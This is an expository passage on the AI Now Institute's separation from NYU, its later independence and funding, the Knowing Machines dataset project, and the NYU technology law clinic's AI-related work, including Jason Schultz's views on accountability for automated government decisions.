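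Eli Hadley is a better match. Richardson and colleagues thanked Hadley and nine others for "support and assistance" with their 2019 litigation report. Santana Jackson, a former clinic student, named Eli Hadley as her partner on two clinic projects. One was an amicus brief about police who repeatedly searched a copy of a suspect's hard drive, and the other was a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission about the advertising identifiers on Apple and Google phones. The name is uncommon and both sources come from the same circle at NYU, so this is probably one person. But Jackson said she did both projects with the ACLU, and she gave no dates. Hadley could have helped with the litigation report before, after or outside the clinic. At least three of the others thanked were AI Now researchers who co-wrote the institute's annual report, *AI Now 2019 Report* (Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues, 2019).

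Amanda Levendowski, the former clinic teacher, contributed more. Reisman and colleagues thanked her and Richardson for help "drafting and editing" the impact assessment report, and listed separately the people who had only commented on it. They did not mention the clinic or its students. Esha Bhandari is listed among the commenters and also appears in the toolkit, but she had probably not yet started teaching at the clinic.

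## What changed after AI Now left NYU

Richardson and Crawford, who wrote much of AI Now's legal research with Schultz, took positions elsewhere before the institute left NYU. Schultz and the clinic stayed. Neither AI Now nor NYU is known to have publicly explained the separation, so the order of events is the best evidence about it.

### The departures

Richardson became a visiting scholar at Rutgers Law School in August 2020, and her job as AI Now's director of policy research ended that October. In July 2021, she joined the White House science office, where Schultz had once worked.

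Crawford became a research professor at the University of Southern California (USC) in March 2021. USC Annenberg, the university's communication school, called her AI Now's co-founder in its announcement and mentioned no current post there. March 2021 is the best available date for her departure from AI Now, but she may have kept a role there for a while, since she often held several posts at once, as she had at NYU and Microsoft.

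Whittaker was still the institute's faculty director when she announced on 3 November 2021 that she was joining the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law. Lina Khan, the agency's chair, confirmed the appointment on 19 November, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Chair Khan Brings on AI Policy Advice From NYU Researchers* (2021). Khan also hired Amba Kak, AI Now's director of global policy, and Sarah Myers West, a research scholar there. The FTC put all three in an informal AI Strategy Group that advised staff across the agency. Richardson joined as an adviser to Khan in February 2022.

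The AI Now Institute lists no press coverage between the day of Khan's announcement and 22 December 2022. It became independent in mid-2022, during that gap. It is unclear whether the absence of its leaders affected the separation. By March 2023, Kak was speaking to *The New York Times* as AI Now's executive director.

### AI Now on its own

AI Now has become a nonprofit with 501(c)(3) charitable status in the US. Kak and West are its co-executive directors, and Whittaker is its chief adviser. The institute says it looks for moments when policy can change and works with allies to use them. Its main concerns are commercial surveillance, the power of a few large companies and their lack of accountability to the public.

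The research with Schultz had mostly been about government agencies and the software they bought. AI Now continued that work in August 2021 with a report on algorithmic accountability in the public sector. Its recent work is more often about technology companies and the laws that govern them. In May 2025, Kak testified to a House committee against a proposed ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws. That July, AI Now announced a "People's AI Action Plan" to counter the Trump administration's plan, which it considered industry-backed.

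On 19 October 2026, AI Now and the media organisation More Perfect Union held a People's AI Assembly in New York, where the city's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, backed a major expansion of New York's moratorium on data centres. A moratorium is a much blunter tool than the impact assessment of 2018, which evaluates whether one agency should use one system, because it delays the data centres where companies train and run all kinds of systems. Richardson has worked in the mayor's office as a senior technology adviser since March 2026, but nothing connects her to the event.

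One argument from the 2019 workshop has carried over. Amrein-Beardsley warned lawyers there about government agencies that audited themselves. In a September 2026 op-ed, Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, made a similar argument about AI companies. According to the AI Now Institute, she wrote that these companies should face independent oversight and meaningful penalties, as airlines and banks do.

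### Money from the industry

AI Now currently gets its money from foundations and does not accept corporate donations, including from the technology companies it studies. In 2017, though, both of its founders worked for technology companies, Crawford at Microsoft and Whittaker at Google. Whittaker left Google in 2019, according to Business Insider's *A former Google employee activist who helped organize a huge walkout* (2021). Crawford was still at Microsoft Research when she joined USC.

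Such ties might lead researchers to go easy on a company that pays them, or to avoid questions that would embarrass it. AI Now says it has never let funders or affiliated institutions, "past or present", choose its subjects or influence its findings, and it offers its published research as proof. Whittaker's record supports this to some extent, since she helped organise a mass walkout at Google while she worked there. But it is hard to tell from the walkout or the research whether the institute avoided any subjects, since there would be no study to examine.

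A ban on corporate donations is easier to check than a promise of independence. But the ban, as AI Now states it, covers gifts to the institute and not its staff's outside jobs, so it alone would not have ruled out the 2017 arrangement. Foundations have priorities too, but AI Now says its grants generally support its broad goals and are not tied to particular projects.

### The end of Schultz's role

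Nobody seems to have announced when Schultz stopped leading AI Now's law and policy work. The institute's November 2026 staff list includes neither him nor Crawford. The list covers outside advisers, fellows and a scholar in residence, so he could have been on it while keeping his job at NYU.

One NYU profile still calls Schultz AI Now's area lead. The profile is undated but links to a paper he co-wrote in 2022, so somebody updated it that year or later. Either he kept the title until around the time AI Now left, or whoever added the link didn't remove an old title. His biography on the clinic's page does not mention AI Now. The last firm date for the role is September 2019, and he most likely gave it up by the time the institute became independent.

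### Knowing Machines

Schultz and Crawford continued to collaborate on Knowing Machines, a project that studies the datasets developers use to train AI systems, including who made them, what they contain and how they shape the way a system represents the world. One of its subjects is "ground truth", the answers that developers treat as correct during training. For example, if someone has labelled a photograph of a face "angry", a system learns from that label as if it were correct, even if the person wasn't angry.

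The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, which funds scientific research, sponsors the Knowing Machines project. Crawford is the lead investigator, and Schultz and Mike Ananny, a communication professor at USC, are co-investigators, according to Knowing Machines. The Engelberg Center's *Knowing Machines* lists the project as one of the center's own.

AI Now had earlier started a programme on the same subject with money from the same foundation. The AI Now Institute's *Announcing AI Now's Data Genesis Program* set out plans to trace the origins of important datasets, map them visually and bring together experts. Crawford and Whittaker were to oversee the programme. In 2019 the Sloan Foundation (2019) gave NYU $1,999,053 for three years of work by Whittaker, Crawford and Schultz, and named Schultz as the investigator. The grant was for workshops, visualisations and studies of the history of major datasets,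 which closely matches the Data Genesis plan.

Members of Knowing Machines were presenting research by May 2022, about when a three-year grant from 2019 would have been ending. The subject, the funder and two of the three researchers were the same as for that grant. Knowing Machines therefore looks like a continuation of the work begun at AI Now, although Whittaker is not on its team and neither organisation states a connection between the two.

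The project does have several connections to the clinic. Jake Karr joined the project while he was the clinic's deputy director, according to Tech Policy Press' *Jake Karr*. Melodi Dincer, the project's legal research fellow, had been a clinic student and then wrote briefs on biometric privacy at EPIC. Nicola Morrow, a former member of the project, had also been in the clinic.

Much of the project's legal work concerned Clearview AI, a company that collects people's photographs from the internet for a facial recognition system used by police. In September 2022, Schultz and Dincer filed an amicus brief for a group of scholars in *Renderos v. Clearview AI*, a California state court case. That December, Knowing Machines commented on an FTC proposal to regulate commercial surveillance.

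In its defence, Clearview argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, allows it to collect the photographs and train its system on them. Karr and Whyte (2023) used the same amendment to argue against the technology in *The First Amendment Should Protect Us from Facial Recognition Technologies*, pointing out that police can use such systems against peaceful protesters, whose speech the amendment also protects. Talya Whyte was then an NYU law student and worked on Knowing Machines, but the article was not clinic work.

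### The clinic's own AI work

The clinic's best-documented AI project predates the separation. It was for ml5.js, a free software library that lets artists and students use machine learning in a web browser. The library's developers, based at NYU's Tisch School of the Arts, wanted to discourage harmful uses. According to *ml5 call for comment* (Weinberg, 2021), they asked the Engelberg Center and the clinic whether the library's licence could do this. Two students, Austin Gillett and Jesse Kirkland, worked on the answer in spring 2020 under Schultz and his then deputy, Chris Morten. The developers released a new licence in May 2021.

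An ordinary open source licence lets people use the software for almost anything. The ml5.js licence also requires them to follow the project's code of conduct, and a committee makes the final decision on reported violations. Over time, the software automatically moves to fully permissive terms. Kyle Mitchell, a lawyer who had long wanted software licences to incorporate codes of conduct, welcomed the design in *ml5.js Takes a Stand* (2021).

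Others in open source dislike licences of this kind because they think users should be free to do what they like with software. The Engelberg Center's *Technology Law & Policy Clinic Supports ml5.js* acknowledges that objection. Enforcement is also difficult, because the committee can act only on violations it hears about, and it may never find out that a company has built the library into a private product.

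AI was a small part of what the clinic made public. The Engelberg Center's *Technology Law & Policy Clinic Celebrates Students’ Pro Bono Work* introduces seven projects from around 2020–21, and only ml5.js was about AI. The others included briefs on pole-mounted police cameras and searches of digital devices, and a request to protect people's right to repair their devices. Morrow also helped with clinic briefs that involved biometric surveillance.

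The latest entries on NYU Law's list of the clinic's public matters date from December 2022. They include a complaint with EPIC about the data practices of Rocket Money, a personal finance app, and a copyright brief for the NAACP. AI Now is not listed as a client. There is no known joint work by the clinic and AI Now since the separation, but the list is too incomplete to rule it out. For example, it omits the Brooklyn letter that Ajayi described.

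NYU Law's *Technology Law & Policy Clinic Team* now lists Schultz, Wessler and Patrick K. Lin as teachers. Karr is no longer among them. Lin is a clinical teaching fellow who also works for the Science, Health & Information Clinic and has written a book on how institutions use technology to watch, police and make decisions about the public. PhilPeople's *Patrick K. Lin* gives his title as deputy director, but the law school's page is the better source.

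Generative AI has also become a problem for the clinic's teaching. In 2024, Schultz and Karr published an article on the "incompatibility" of generative AI with clinical legal education. By August 2026, Schultz accepted that students might use it, as long as they understood the result. He goes through their work with them in person, and said that the few who had let AI produce it were easy to spot.

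### Schultz at Canva and on government AI

Schultz, who had studied companies' AI from outside, was global head of AI policy at Canva, a design software company, from 2024 to 2025. According to socialscience.international's *Jason Schultz*, he worked with its researchers, engineers and lawyers on responsible AI practices as regulations changed around the world. He also kept writing with Crawford, and in 2024 they published two articles on generative AI and copyright.

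Schultz returned to government decisions in an interview published that August, *Jason Schultz On Generative AI in Legal Education* (Singh, 2026). He said that predictive policing, bail scores and Medicaid software had been flawed for years, but that people could at least see the worst cases and take them to court. He was more worried about systems that decide with no meaningful human involvement. A person refused unemployment benefits might have a right to appeal, but would still need to find an official who cared enough to overrule the system.

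Schultz called this a difference in kind from the older systems. Michigan's unemployment system is a partial counterexample because it also made its findings automatically, but the people accused could identify and challenge its rules, such as the ten-day deadline. In 2026, Schultz feared that millions of opaque decisions would feed into one another, with no single file in which anyone could find the bias. He gave the example of a university using AI to choose 150 students from 20,000 applicants through a ranking nobody could explain.

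He also expected people to get used to a certain rate of error in government AI. He said there was "essentially zero accountability structure" in warfare for autonomous weapons that kill civilians without a human order.

The usual safeguard is to require a human to take part in each decision, and Schultz said most proposals for fairness relied on some version of this. AI Now has been more sceptical, and in June 2021 it publicised a *Slate* article arguing that human oversight offers "false comfort" and distracts from systems that are harmful in themselves. An official who approves whatever the software recommends does little to protect the person affected.

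Singh asked how courts should respond, but Schultz did not propose a remedy. He and Crawford had argued in 2019 that vendors should be held to the Constitution. That argument suggests a remedy, since full automation should strengthen the case against the vendor. The plaintiffs would still have to show what the software had done to them, which is harder without a file to examine.
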